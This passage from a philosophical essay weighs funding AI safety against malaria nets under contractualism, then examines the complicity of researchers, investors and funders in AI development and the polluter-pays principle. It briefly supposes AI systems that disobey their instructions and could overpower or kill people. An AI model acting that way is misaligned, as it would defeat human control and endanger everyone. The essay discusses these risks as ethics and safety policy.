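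An AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens or nobody. Ex post, Arthur therefore has to consider 100 million possible deaths, each discounted by 99.99995%. He can't say that 50 citizens will die unless he funds the research, though that would be roughly right if each citizen ran a separate risk, as with a disease that strikes people one by one. He also can't tell the patients that he let them die because he expected to save others, since he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

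Marina Moreno makes the same point with smaller numbers in an article in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). If a ship has 1,000 people on board, lowering its chance of sinking by 1 in 1,000 saves one person in expectation. So does a drug that independently lowers each of 1,000 patients' risk of death by 1 in 1,000. But the drug has a 63% chance of saving at least one person, compared with 0.1% for the work on the ship.

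The ex post version makes the gap wider for the donor. She is practically certain that some children will live because of the nets, so the strongest claims for the nets are almost undiscounted. Each claim to the AI grant is worth one 80-millionth of a full claim. So the donor can prefer nets to the AI grant without relying on the ex ante version and its bad verdict about the city.

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that Arthur could first decide which harms are serious enough to compete, and discount them for probability afterwards. One death is serious enough to compete with another, so Arthur would add up the 100 million claims, discount the total to 50 lives, and fund the research. Curran replies that this rule would forbid a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because inconvenience to passengers could never compete with the inhabitant's death, however unlikely a crash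 was.

A more flexible rule might avoid this by letting any risk of death compete with any other, and letting inconvenience compete with a tiny risk of death. Passengers' convenience could then outweigh a tiny risk, and enough tiny risks could outweigh a certain death, but convenience could never outweigh a certain death. This is the same kind of circle as in the case of the legs and wrists, which supporters of limited aggregation already have to accept. So Curran's argument is strongest against contractualists who refuse to add claims at all.

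### One gift or the whole programme

Each person's claim to the AI grant is weak partly because the donor has only a million dollars. If 48,000 donors made the same grant, and each grant was as effective as the first, they would spend 48 billion dollars and cut everyone's risk by about 6 in 10,000. Every living person would then gain as much as someone who sleeps under a net.

The case for nets doesn't depend on the size of the gift in this way, because six dollars buys one net and gives each of two people the full 6 in 10,000. A gift to something that protects everybody at once, such as a flood wall, looks worse the smaller it is, even if the wall as a whole is an excellent investment. A contractualist who judges each small gift separately would therefore never build the wall.

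One commenter in the forum discussion shows that contractualism's verdict can depend on how acts are divided up. A donor is certain to help A and wonders whether to investigate B and C as well. If she considers both at once, each of the three would have a 1 in 3 chance of her help. A would lose 67 percentage points while B and C would gain 33 each, so A has the strongest complaint and she shouldn't investigate. If she considers B first, A loses 50 points and B gains 50, which is permissible. If she then considers C, A and B would lose 17 points each and C would gain 33, so she should add C. The two steps together leave each person with a 1 in 3 chance, the same outcome she shouldn't bring about in one step.

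Scanlon's theory is about principles that people generally follow, so the programme seems a fairer unit than the gift. But the donor should then compare the AI programme with an equally large programme of nets. Suppose 500 million people live in places where nets work as well as in the example. Protecting all of them once costs 1.5 billion dollars, so 48 billion pays for 32 rounds. The table assumes that in both programmes, every later million dollars is as effective as the first.

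| | 1 million dollars | 48 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by nets | 200 | 9.6 million |
| Expected lives saved by AI safety | 100 | 4.8 million |
| Each person's gain from nets, ex ante | 6 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Each person's gain from AI safety, ex ante | 1 in 80 million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Strongest claim to nets, ex post | Almost a full claim | Almost a full claim |
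| Strongest claim to AI safety, ex post | 1 in 80 million of a full claim | 6 in 10,000 of a full claim |

At this scale the ex ante gap falls from 48,000 to about 32, but nets still come first. Someone who judges single gifts will never fund AI safety while anybody has a stronger claim, but someone who judges programmes can fund it once the most useful nets are paid for. She might even fund it earlier, because 32 rounds of nets would last for decades and nobody has to buy the last round now.

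Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers whether contractualism can avoid an implausible result if it judges programmes. A volcano above a city of 10 million has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could save Donald, a dying patient in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but on both versions of contractualism Donald's claim is far stronger than any one resident's. Curran agrees that favouring Donald would be hard to accept, since governments plainly ought to guard against natural disasters.

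She answers that a government can defend its disaster protection programme as a whole. She compares a single project to a lottery ticket that would save 100,000 people if it won. If each lottery has 1,000 tickets, one ticket will almost certainly save nobody, but buying one ticket in each of 3,000 lotteries gives about a 95% chance of winning at least once. A country that protects itself against floods, earthquakes and volcanoes can likewise expect to save somebody eventually, so the ex post claims in favour of the programme are strong.

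Curran thinks a similar defence of work on catastrophic risk would need an impractical number of projects. Even an AI safety programme that completely removed a 10% risk of extinction would have a 90% chance of saving nobody, because the catastrophe would not have happened without the programme either. On the ex post version, the size of the risk therefore also limits how strong anyone's claim to AI safety can be.

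Curran admits that her defence has gaps. The claims supporting a disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives are still discounted, and a useless project could be justified by being bundled with a good programme. She also suggests a different defence. Planners already know how to build houses that survive earthquakes, so the benefit depends only on an earthquake happening. Long-term projects, by contrast, have low odds because nobody knows whether they would work. That description fits current AI safety research, but it would not fit a proven method of containing an AI system.

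### Whether nets pass the same test

Each resident below the volcano would have their risk of death reduced by 5 in 10,000, slightly less than a net reduces it for the person sleeping under it. So an ex ante contractualist who would save Donald rather than the city should probably also save him rather than buy nets. The named child who needs a 50,000-dollar heart operation has a claim about 1,650 times as strong as that of someone who would sleep under a net, so the donor would pay for twenty operations instead of nets.

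Several commenters raise this objection. One also estimates that where 30% of people catch malaria each year, a net might lower a child's risk of death by as much as 15 percentage points if the child has a weak immune system and would have a 50% chance of dying from the disease. On the ex ante version of contractualism, a donor should look for such children before paying for nets for everyone.

Fischer replies that a donor could apply contractualism only to the options she already takes seriously, but a hospital appeal is a serious option. He also suggests that people have weaker claims to large amounts of money than to small ones. This helps the nets, but it helps the AI grant even more. If a claim shrinks in proportion to its cost, the donor divides each person's gain by the money spent on her. The result is the expected number of lives saved per dollar, which is 1 in 50,000 for the child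 with the heart defect, 1 in 5,000 for each person sleeping under a net, and 1 in 10,000 for each person protected by the grant. The nets are again only twice as good as the grant.

Fischer accepts that the problem is "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has horrible implications, and he values the idea behind this one, that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable. One commenter replies that no defender of the ex ante version seems willing to save one identified person and let a million unidentified people die.

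Ex post contractualism handles this comparison better. Because the nets will almost certainly save about 200 children, those children's claims are as strong as those of the twenty who need operations. An ex post contractualist can therefore rank the nets above the operations, since they save more children, and the operations above the AI grant. She still has trouble with the vaccine that protects nearly every child completely, but this doesn't affect the choice between nets and AI safety.

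### If the danger is high and near

AI puts everyone alive at risk, and some people may face a larger risk from it than from malaria. Fischer and his co-author concede that even contractualism favours work on AI over aid if the risk is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough. They doubt that most people's estimates meet those conditions.

Curran replies that a claim depends on how much the donor can reduce the risk, and a high risk can be just as hard to reduce as a low one. A man with a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has a lot to complain about, but the donor's grant reduces that risk by only 1 in 80 million. Curran allows that a small improvement might count for more the worse off someone expects to be. Even if that doubled or tripled the claim, the gap would remain very large.

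The grant would match the nets on the ex ante version only if a million dollars cut the risk of extinction by 6 in 10,000. At that rate, 165 million dollars would remove a 10% risk. Hardly anyone thinks reducing the risk is that cheap, though one commenter says that many people worried about AI would expect 100 million dollars to cut it by more than a percentage point. That is about 8,000 times the effect assumed for the donor. Fischer says he is pessimistic about reducing AI risk. He also says that even mildly cautious donors should lean towards nets, because safety work might increase the risk.

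Counting what people would gain by surviving would also strengthen the claims of those at risk from AI. If AI eventually let people live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, avoiding extinction would be worth 35 times as much to each person as 40 years of life, and the gap would fall from 48,000 to about 1,400. But a child who survives malaria might live to enjoy the same technology, which would strengthen her claim too.

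Some people also fear fates worse than death. Fischer and his co-author accept that someone facing a 1 in 5,000 risk of fifty years of torture could have a stronger claim to have their risk halved than someone facing a 20% risk of death. They doubt that this helps the case for AI safety much, since an AI would have to go wrong in a very specific way to keep people alive and torture them.

### What contractualists find wrong with extinction

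Moreno asks whether the case for prioritising the long term depends on aggregating different people's claims. At first it seems not to. Most people who will ever live probably haven't been born, so the person with the worst life and the person whom help could benefit most are probably both among them. A donor who considers only the strongest individual claim would then focus on people in the far future.

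Moreno thinks this fails once the donor considers her chance of helping. The donor can be fairly sure that the right gift will protect someone from malaria, but not that anything she does will reach the worst-off person in a thousand years. Extinction and a badly designed superintelligence would also affect everyone together, as the sinking ship does. Moreno concludes that people who refuse to aggregate should focus on the near and medium term, but may support work on extinction risk if it is likely enough to succeed.

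Contractualists needn't ignore the far future completely. Curran mentions leaving money in trust, which might benefit future people fairly reliably. Bringing progress forward by five years might also be more reliable than trying to prevent a catastrophe, but each person would gain only a little, so each person's claim would still be weak.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered, from a contractualist standpoint, four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation and intelligent life, bring painful or early deaths, and cause living people psychological harm. She argued that only the last two could make it wrong, because someone who never exists can't object to a principle, and the loss of civilisation gives nobody grounds to object unless it makes their life worse.

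On this view, a peaceful extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely chose to have no children. Many people will find that hard to accept. An AI catastrophe, however, would kill eight billion people, or take away their control over their lives, without their agreement. Contractualists can therefore object to it strongly without appealing to future generations.

Scanlon presented contractualism as an account of what people owe to one another, not of everything that matters. The donor could therefore care about the survival of humanity, as she might care about a great cathedral, without owing it to anyone to protect it. But Fischer thinks a contractualist could say that what we owe to each other comes first. On that view, if the donor owes it to children to buy nets, she may spend only money she doesn't owe to anyone on the survival of humanity.

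### Condemning the developers and buying nets anyway

The people at risk from AI have a weak claim on the donor's money but a strong objection to what AI developers do. If AI development as a whole has a 5% chance of killing everyone, each person can object to a risk of death about 80 times as large as the reduction someone gets from a net, and 4 million times as large as the reduction each person gets from the grant. The grant's benefit to each person is small because one donor can do little to reduce the danger, so it doesn't weaken anyone's objection to developers.

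The objection isn't automatically decisive, because other people may have strong claims on the developer's side. If faster progress would give a dying woman a 20% chance of a cure, she stands to gain more than any healthy person stands to lose from a 5% risk. A contractualist who compared only these two amounts would have to side with her. But she could perhaps get the cure from AI tools that couldn't overpower anyone. Contractualists can also treat the healthy person's objection to being endangered as stronger than the dying woman's objection to not being helped, for the same reason that surgeons may not kill one healthy man for his organs.

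So a contractualist can condemn AI developers and still tell the donor to buy nets. Fischer and his co-author give a simpler case. Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window, and he can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a valid claim against Bill, but he should save Carl. If even Bill may save a stranger before repairing the wrong he did, the donor, who hasn't wronged the people at risk from AI, may put the children first. But Ann's loss is trivial, while an AI catastrophe would be as bad for each victim as fatal malaria is for a child. The donor chooses the nets because she can do so little about the catastrophe.

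The comparison would be different for someone with more power over AI developers. A government that could cut the risk from 5% to 4% with a single law would give every citizen a gain of 1 in 100, about 16 times what someone gets from a net. On the ex ante version, each citizen would have a stronger claim to that law than someone who would sleep under a net has to the donor's million. A legislator could not justify voting against the law by pointing out that a private donor would do better to buy nets.

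## Complicity of safety researchers and funders in AI development

The legislator and the donor are both outside the AI companies, but many of the people who worry most about AI work for the companies, have invested in them, or pay for research that they use. Premise 5 of the argument from wrongful risk is that the AI grant does not make the donor a party to the wrong. If AI development is wrongful, this premise needs checking, because a person can share responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits.

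### What makes someone complicit

According to *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does whenever they intentionally take part, however little difference their own part makes. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each intends the picnic they will have together, and Kutz thinks people take part in wrongs in the same way. He describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts them in land mines as well as consumer goods. The engineer may dislike the mines, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. In another case, Miriam is a pacifist whose university lab does research for the Defense Department that will probably lead to weapons. She insists that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her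 work makes sense only as part of the Department's project.

Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, since some people easily keep their jobs and principles separate. She asks instead whether a person's description of her role fits the institution that gives her the role. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp staff for corruption and unauthorised killings and saw himself as a servant of justice. He could be that kind of judge only by accepting the SS and its rules. AI companies are nothing like the SS, but her question is useful for their staff. A safety researcher who describes her job as protecting the public should ask whether the company would ever let her delay a release.

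*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017) explains complicity by causation. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, or at least a contribution that could have had an effect. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who only pardons a past wrong has not contributed to it. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) similarly holds that accomplices make a difference through what the principals do. It treats profiting from a wrong separately, as when a company cuts its costs by using roads that slaves built.

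An accomplice needn't share the wrongdoer's aims. On Lepora and Goodin's account, as Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, describe it, her contribution must be voluntary, and she must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and that the thing is wrong. A summary of their 2013 book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame she deserves:

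blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor's responsibility depends on how freely she acts and how much she knows. Her contribution depends on how essential her part is, how close it is to the harm, and whether she can reverse it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so he gets no blame. Someone who shares none of the robbers' aims can still get some blame through the first half of the formula. The second half, which covers shared purpose, is odd because it leaves out badness. Sharing a murderer's purpose would add no more blame than sharing a shoplifter's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

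An AI catastrophe could be so bad that even a tiny contribution to it would carry serious blame. But the catastrophe may never happen, so the wrong is exposing people to the risk of it. The table gives rough judgments of how the main factors apply to five people, assuming that AI development is wrongful.

| | Contribution to the risk | Shares the company's aims | Can undo the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
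| Engineer who trains larger models | Direct | Usually | Hardly, once the model exists |
| Safety researcher inside a company | Mixed, since her work may reduce the danger and improve the product | Partly | Can resign, but the company keeps the results |
| Outside researcher whose published method a company adopts | Indirect | Often not | No |
| Early investor | Money when the company most needs it | At least in its growth | Can sell the shares, but the company keeps the money |
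| Charity that receives donated shares | Almost none | No | Can return the gift |

Complicity always counts against an action but doesn't settle whether it is wrong overall. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers who have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. Supplying him may be the lesser evil, but they think it more honest to admit that it is an evil than to plead good intentions. Stanbury and colleagues, who write about doctors in fertility clinics that promote unproven treatments, think an accomplice should respond in some meaningful way, either by challenging the practice, by reducing her part in it, or by openly justifying her part while raising her concerns.

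### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical weapons. George opposes chemical weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder. Utilitarians think George should obviously accept.

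The colleague's argument depends on how likely someone else is to take the job if George refuses. Suppose the rival would do 10 units of weapons research a year and George would do 6. If the laboratory is sure to hire the rival, George cuts the research by 4 units by accepting. If there is only a 50% chance that it would fill the post, the rival's expected output is 5 units, so George adds one unit on average by accepting. He slows the research on average only if the chance is above 60%. The argument is weaker for an AI company that would hire both George and his rival than for a laboratory with one vacancy, because George would not keep the rival out by joining the company.

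Williams stipulates that the rival will get the job, and he still doubts that George should take it. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he argues that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that utilitarians can't explain this. If George refuses and the rival makes better weapons, this happens partly because George refused, but the rival makes them. He also argues that utilitarians can't justify refusing by appealing to how bad George would feel. If accepting is right, they have to regard his bad feelings as irrational, whereas George regards them as a sign that accepting is wrong.

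Being replaceable also doesn't stop George from being complicit. *An ethical defense of safer supply* reports that, on Gregory Mellema's account of complicity, if Red sells Pat the gun Pat uses to commit a murder, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere.

But the replacement argument sometimes works. A conscript might volunteer for a firing squad in place of an excellent marksman and then deliberately aim wide. He lowers the prisoner's chance of dying and seems to do nothing wrong. If he instead aims at the prisoner's heart but is a poor shot, the prisoner is still better off than with the marksman, yet the conscript has tried to kill him. If George accepts the job and does his best at it, he is like the conscript who aims at the heart. The replacement argument is stronger for someone who takes the post and doesn't do the harmful work.

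Many safety researchers would say that this describes them. But safety work at a weapons laboratory might consist of designing shells that don't leak in storage, which protects the soldiers and the people who live near the depot and also lets the army keep more shells.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's entire future, and held that no private company, including Anthropic, should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't currently justify anyone building superintelligence, and the only viable defence for building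 it is that somebody else would do so otherwise.

He still thought joining could be both good and permissible. AI systems will have more and more influence, so it matters what values their makers try to give them, and philosophers are unusually well suited to that work. He also thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study the most capable models, publish evidence when they behave dangerously and support regulation with some authority. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would cost it a lot of money.

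Carlsmith didn't think his decision to join Anthropic depended on whether the company is good overall. An employee normally strengthens whatever her employer is doing, but her own work can push in a better direction. Joining could then be beneficial, though he saw that it might still be impermissible. In judging it permissible, he relied mostly on his intuition that safety researchers he knows at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger, are acting rightly. This is the weakest part of his case, because anyone who believes that safety researchers shouldn't work there won't share that intuition.

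He gave some weight to the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Some people think that those worried about AI should campaign from outside to stop or slow its development, and one critic wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. He replied that a pause mainly gives safety researchers more time, so somebody has to do the research, and that insiders can also press for restraint. He worried about being able to speak freely, and agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only what he writes about his work there.

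The sharpest disagreement was over Carlsmith's shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, so someone who judges whether a model is safe stands to lose a lot of money by deciding it isn't. A critic argued that refusing the equity was one of the most basic precautions he could take. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest is real, but decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. Another employee said he had never noticed his equity affecting what he argued for inside the company. As someone pointed out, this is poor evidence, because people don't notice everything that influences them. A better reply is that friends and colleagues who all believe in the company may distort a person's judgment more than money does. But that is a reason to worry about both, and Carlsmith could have refused the shares and still worked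 there, though he couldn't have avoided having colleagues.

By Lepora and Goodin's criteria, Carlsmith acts freely and knows more about the danger than almost anyone. He doesn't want a race, but he helps to make the product. The summary of their book classes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later abuses, and consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime as co-principals. Shaping Claude's character is closer to what the consultants do. But the consultants adopt the regime's plan, while Carlsmith says he would support the right kind of ban on building superintelligence, so he is probably better described as an accomplice than as a co-principal. His public explanation is a good example of the response that Stanbury and colleagues ask for. He also wrote that if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave,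 though he will have to judge this while he works at the company and stands to gain from its shares.

### Whether safety work speeds the companies up

Critics of safety work at AI companies base much of their historical case on *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published a way to train AI systems with human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns what they prefer. The method needed little human work, because people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Amodei's safety team wanted to use it on a language model good enough to discuss human values, so they helped build a larger one, GPT-2.

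Amodei then argued that OpenAI should build the next model as fast as possible and delay its release, which would leave time to make it safe before competitors caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use ten thousand specialised chips at once, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Facebook started pressing their employers for bigger models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety team, had already circulated a memo there in favour of scaling. Training with human feedback later helped make ChatGPT polite and useful enough to sell.

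One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and attributes much of this to Amodei's circle. Nobody can check the guess, but Google's leaders didn't commit seriously to such models until ChatGPT alarmed them, which is some evidence against the claim that everyone was about to do the same. The case mostly concerns safety-minded people who built larger models themselves, and tells us much less about people who test finished models for dangerous abilities. It does show how easily work to make a system safe, such as training it with human feedback, turns into making it better.

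Critics also think that safety staff lend the companies credibility, which helps them resist stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. For example, the job board of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked for tackling the world's most pressing problems, including some for software engineers and IT support. A senior figure at Anthropic also warned that New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor violations and so endanger smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies that spend more than 100 million dollars on computing power to train a model. A warning from a company known for caution probably persuades legislators more than the same warning from its rivals would.

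Defenders answer that worried people inside a company can influence the colleagues who build the models, keep a record of ignored concerns and warn the public. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with humanity's future, his warning got attention partly because he had worked there. The defence therefore covers only people who would speak up or resign. The effect of refusing to join is also uncertain. One researcher who had given up improving AI systems about ten years earlier admitted that he couldn't tell how much this had slowed anyone down.

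A rough test of how much safety work contributes to the AI race is whether a company that cared only about profit would pay for it. Such a company would pay to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but it would be much less willing to pay for evidence that its next model is too dangerous to release. A researcher who produces that evidence contributes less to the race, and so does a donor who funds her outside the company.

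### Grants, investments and gifts of shares

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, 30 million dollars over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was meant to influence OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The contribution was voluntary and irreversible, but it wasn't essential. Two years later Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars, more than thirty times as much. Open Philanthropy also knew much less in 2017 than anyone knows now, since OpenAI had not yet built its first GPT model. It should be judged on what it could have foreseen, and it did foresee some danger, because it was paying to reduce it.

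The influence turned out to be worth little. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted. Buying a board seat may still have been reasonable in 2017, but a funder considering a similar deal today has less excuse for optimism.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised 124 million dollars in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, took part. An investor shares a company's aims more than a grant-maker does, since the investment pays off only if the company grows. Investors can also use the replacement argument that if others would have bought the same shares, the company ends up with the same amount of money. But an investor who is that easy to replace can't expect to have much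 influence. The argument is also less convincing for 2021, when Anthropic was new and had no product, than for a later round with plenty of willing buyers.

Early shares in Anthropic are now worth a great deal, and some of that money will go to charity. According to one employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff give away, on up to half of their shares. For later staff it matches gifts one for one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee has shares worth 4 million dollars and gives away half, 8 million dollars goes to charity with the match. If all of it buys malaria nets, it saves 1,600 lives. Her work would cause more deaths than that in expectation if it raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 5 million.

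A utilitarian would compare those two figures and might encourage her to stay. A deontologist wouldn't let her offset one against the other, for the same reason that a driver may not run over one man on her way to save five. Few of the people she endangers get the nets, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. Donating the money is still much better than keeping it.

A charity that accepts the shares only benefits from the wrong, if there is one, and Gardner distinguishes this from complicity. It would be hard to justify leaving children without nets to avoid benefiting in this way. The charity could become complicit in a small way if it praised the company in return, or if it came to depend on the company's success and kept quiet about the risks. It can reduce both dangers by selling the shares at once and not advertising the gift.

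### Withdrawal and repair

A person can usually avoid complicity by withdrawing. She can resign, sell her shares or stop paying for a chatbot, and then give her money to any cause. Avoiding complicity therefore gives her no reason to prefer AI safety to bed nets. She also doesn't become an accomplice by buying nets while others build dangerous systems. Stanbury and colleagues call it acquiescence when a person knows about a wrong and allows it without contributing. A bystander may still have a duty to act, but for the donor that would be a duty of rescue.

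Kutz argues that even the airmen whose own bombs made no difference to the number of deaths at Dresden have a lasting connection to what happened. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, they owe regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who helped to build or fund an AI company might likewise owe some repair to the people it endangers, and giving to a malaria charity wouldn't meet that obligation.

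Since the catastrophe hasn't happened, a researcher or funder who has contributed to the risk may be able to undo her contribution before it hurts anyone. Suppose a woman has planted a bomb that will kill one man unless she goes back to disarm it, but she could use that time to save two strangers from drowning instead. Many people would think she has to go back, because otherwise she will have killed him. So a weight of more than 2, which was hard to believe for other people's wrongs, is easier to accept for one's own.

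The weight may be lower for an accomplice than for the woman with the bomb. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* describes a common compromise in medical ethics, which lets doctors refuse to perform abortions but seems to treat complicity in them as much less serious. The paper holds that this compromise gives complicity too little weight.

Whatever the weight is, it applies only to the risk that a person helped to create. On the assumed figures, an investor whose money raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 80 million could cancel that increase with a grant of a million dollars. After that, she is in the same position as any other donor. A former employee might do more by testifying about what she saw than by giving money. Anyone trying to repair the damage should also be careful not to fund research that the companies will turn into better products.

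Most donors have little to repair. Someone who pays 20 dollars a month for a chatbot gives the company 240 dollars a year, and a proportionate repair would take a tiny part of the donor's million. Complicity is therefore mainly a reason for her to check whether the AI grant would pay for work that a company would otherwise have funded itself. If it would, she would be subsidising the company and premise 5 would fail, a risk she does not run by buying nets.

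## Whether AI developers or philanthropists should pay for AI safety

A donor might refuse to pay for AI safety even where no company would fund the work. According to premise 5 of the argument from rescue, AI developers create the danger, so they, not the donor, should pay to reduce it. Environmental lawyers call the underlying idea the polluter-pays principle.

### From factory smoke to AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972). Under it, a steelworks that has to filter its smoke buys the filters itself, and steel becomes more expensive. The OECD wanted to discourage the waste of clean air and water and to stop countries from giving their own factories an advantage in trade. Its *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation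 of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) added that governments should not normally help polluters pay these costs. It allowed exceptions only for industries in severe difficulty, and only for fixed periods.

An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so a chemical plant that might explode is a closer comparison than smoke, which does harm every day. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) covers such plants. The operator has to pay for reasonable safety measures before any accident, and governments may charge it for inspections and emergency plans. The principle therefore applies to a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, but it covers only measures that public authorities introduce. If a government requires nothing of AI companies, they owe nothing under the OECD's rules, and anyone who thinks they owe more needs a moral argument.

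Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. Shue argues that someone who makes a mess for his own benefit and expects others to clean it up treats them as servants. He concludes that people who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent must take on extra burdens, at least until they have made up for that advantage. He considers the OECD's polluter-pays principle much weaker, because it covers only future pollution.

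However, the forward-looking version is more useful for an AI catastrophe. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to demand payment or make it, so developers can only pay in advance. Paying doesn't entitle them to go ahead. If making a system safe would cost more than the system is worth, the lesson of Shue's rule is that they shouldn't build it.

### Causing the danger, profiting from it and being able to pay

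According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, philosophers mostly rely on three principles to decide who should pay for addressing climate change. People should pay in proportion to how much they caused the problem, how much they benefited from it, or how wealthy they are. A leading AI company owes money for AI safety under the first principle and probably under the other two, although a company that spends more than it earns might deny that it has benefited. Its investors and highly paid staff would find it harder to deny that they have.

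The principles give different answers for people who contributed by accident. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, imagines someone who harms people on the other side of the world by stepping on a particular spot, with no way of knowing that this would happen. Caney thinks it would be unfair to make him pay unless he benefited from stepping there, in which case he should pay no more than he gained. This might excuse a scientist who published a useful algorithm decades ago, but not today's developers, who have heard the warnings and in many cases have issued them.

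Caney also asks who should deal with climate damage that nobody can fairly be charged for, such as damage from the emissions of people who are now dead. AI will probably cause similar damage, for instance if a company goes bankrupt while copies of its model are still in use. Caney thinks wealthy people should pay for such climate damage, and that those whose wealth came from polluting should pay more. A rich person may object that the problem isn't her fault. Caney answers that it isn't the fault of poor people or future victims either, and one of these groups will have to bear the cost.

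Even someone who accepts the polluter-pays principle can think that a rich donor owes something for AI safety. She owes more if she made her money from AI shares than if she made it from a chain of bakeries.

Another of Shue's principles favours the nets. People who lack the essentials for a decent life shouldn't have to help solve a problem that richer people created, unless the rich guarantee them those essentials. He compares making them contribute to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend someone else's leaking roof. If a donor moves her million from nets to AI safety, families in the Congo in effect help to pay for a danger that comes mainly from rich companies. Their case differs from the starving man's, because the same catastrophe would kill them too and they don't own the donor's money. But it would be odd to divert money from them before asking the companies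 to pay.

### The subsidy objection

The argument for donors is as follows:

1. AI developers owe the cost of making their systems safe.
2. They can afford it.
3. A philanthropist who pays for this work subsidises them.
4. Children at risk of malaria have nobody else who owes them protection.

Therefore the donor should buy nets and leave the cost of AI safety to the companies.

Premise 3 can mean that the grant replaces money the company would have spent, or only that the company gets free safety work it ought to have paid for. If the grant replaces company money, it does less good, and the donor can estimate how much less. Suppose a share *c* of her million dollars replaces the company's own spending on safety. The grant then saves 100(1 − *c*) lives in expectation instead of 100. If the company uses the money it saves to build more powerful systems, and each of those dollars adds half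 as much risk as a dollar of safety work removes, the grant saves 100 − 150*c* lives. At *c* = 0.5 it saves 25, and when *c* is above two-thirds it increases the risk.

If the company would never have paid, *c* is zero and the grant saves all 100 lives. The objection is then only that the arrangement is unfair to the donor.

Premise 4 is doubtful. Governments owe their citizens protection from malaria, and if Pogge is right, rich countries owe it to poor ones as compensation. Many of those who owe this protection have also failed to provide it. A donor who refuses to fund AI safety because someone else ought to pay would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out funding bed nets.

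### When the people who should pay don't

Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, use a case from Singer to explain the dispute over whether people must do more than their share when others do less. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults on the bank could each save one, but nine of the adults walk away.

Liam Murphy holds that everyone who is able to help shares the duty to help, and that each person owes only a fair share, even if others don't do theirs. David Miller reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that the people who walked away are moral agents who remain responsible for what they left undone, so justice doesn't require the last adult to do the others' shares as well, though she may have a humanitarian obligation to. Murphy also allows that his view may not apply to some emergencies, so neither philosopher is committed to leaving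 nine children in the water.

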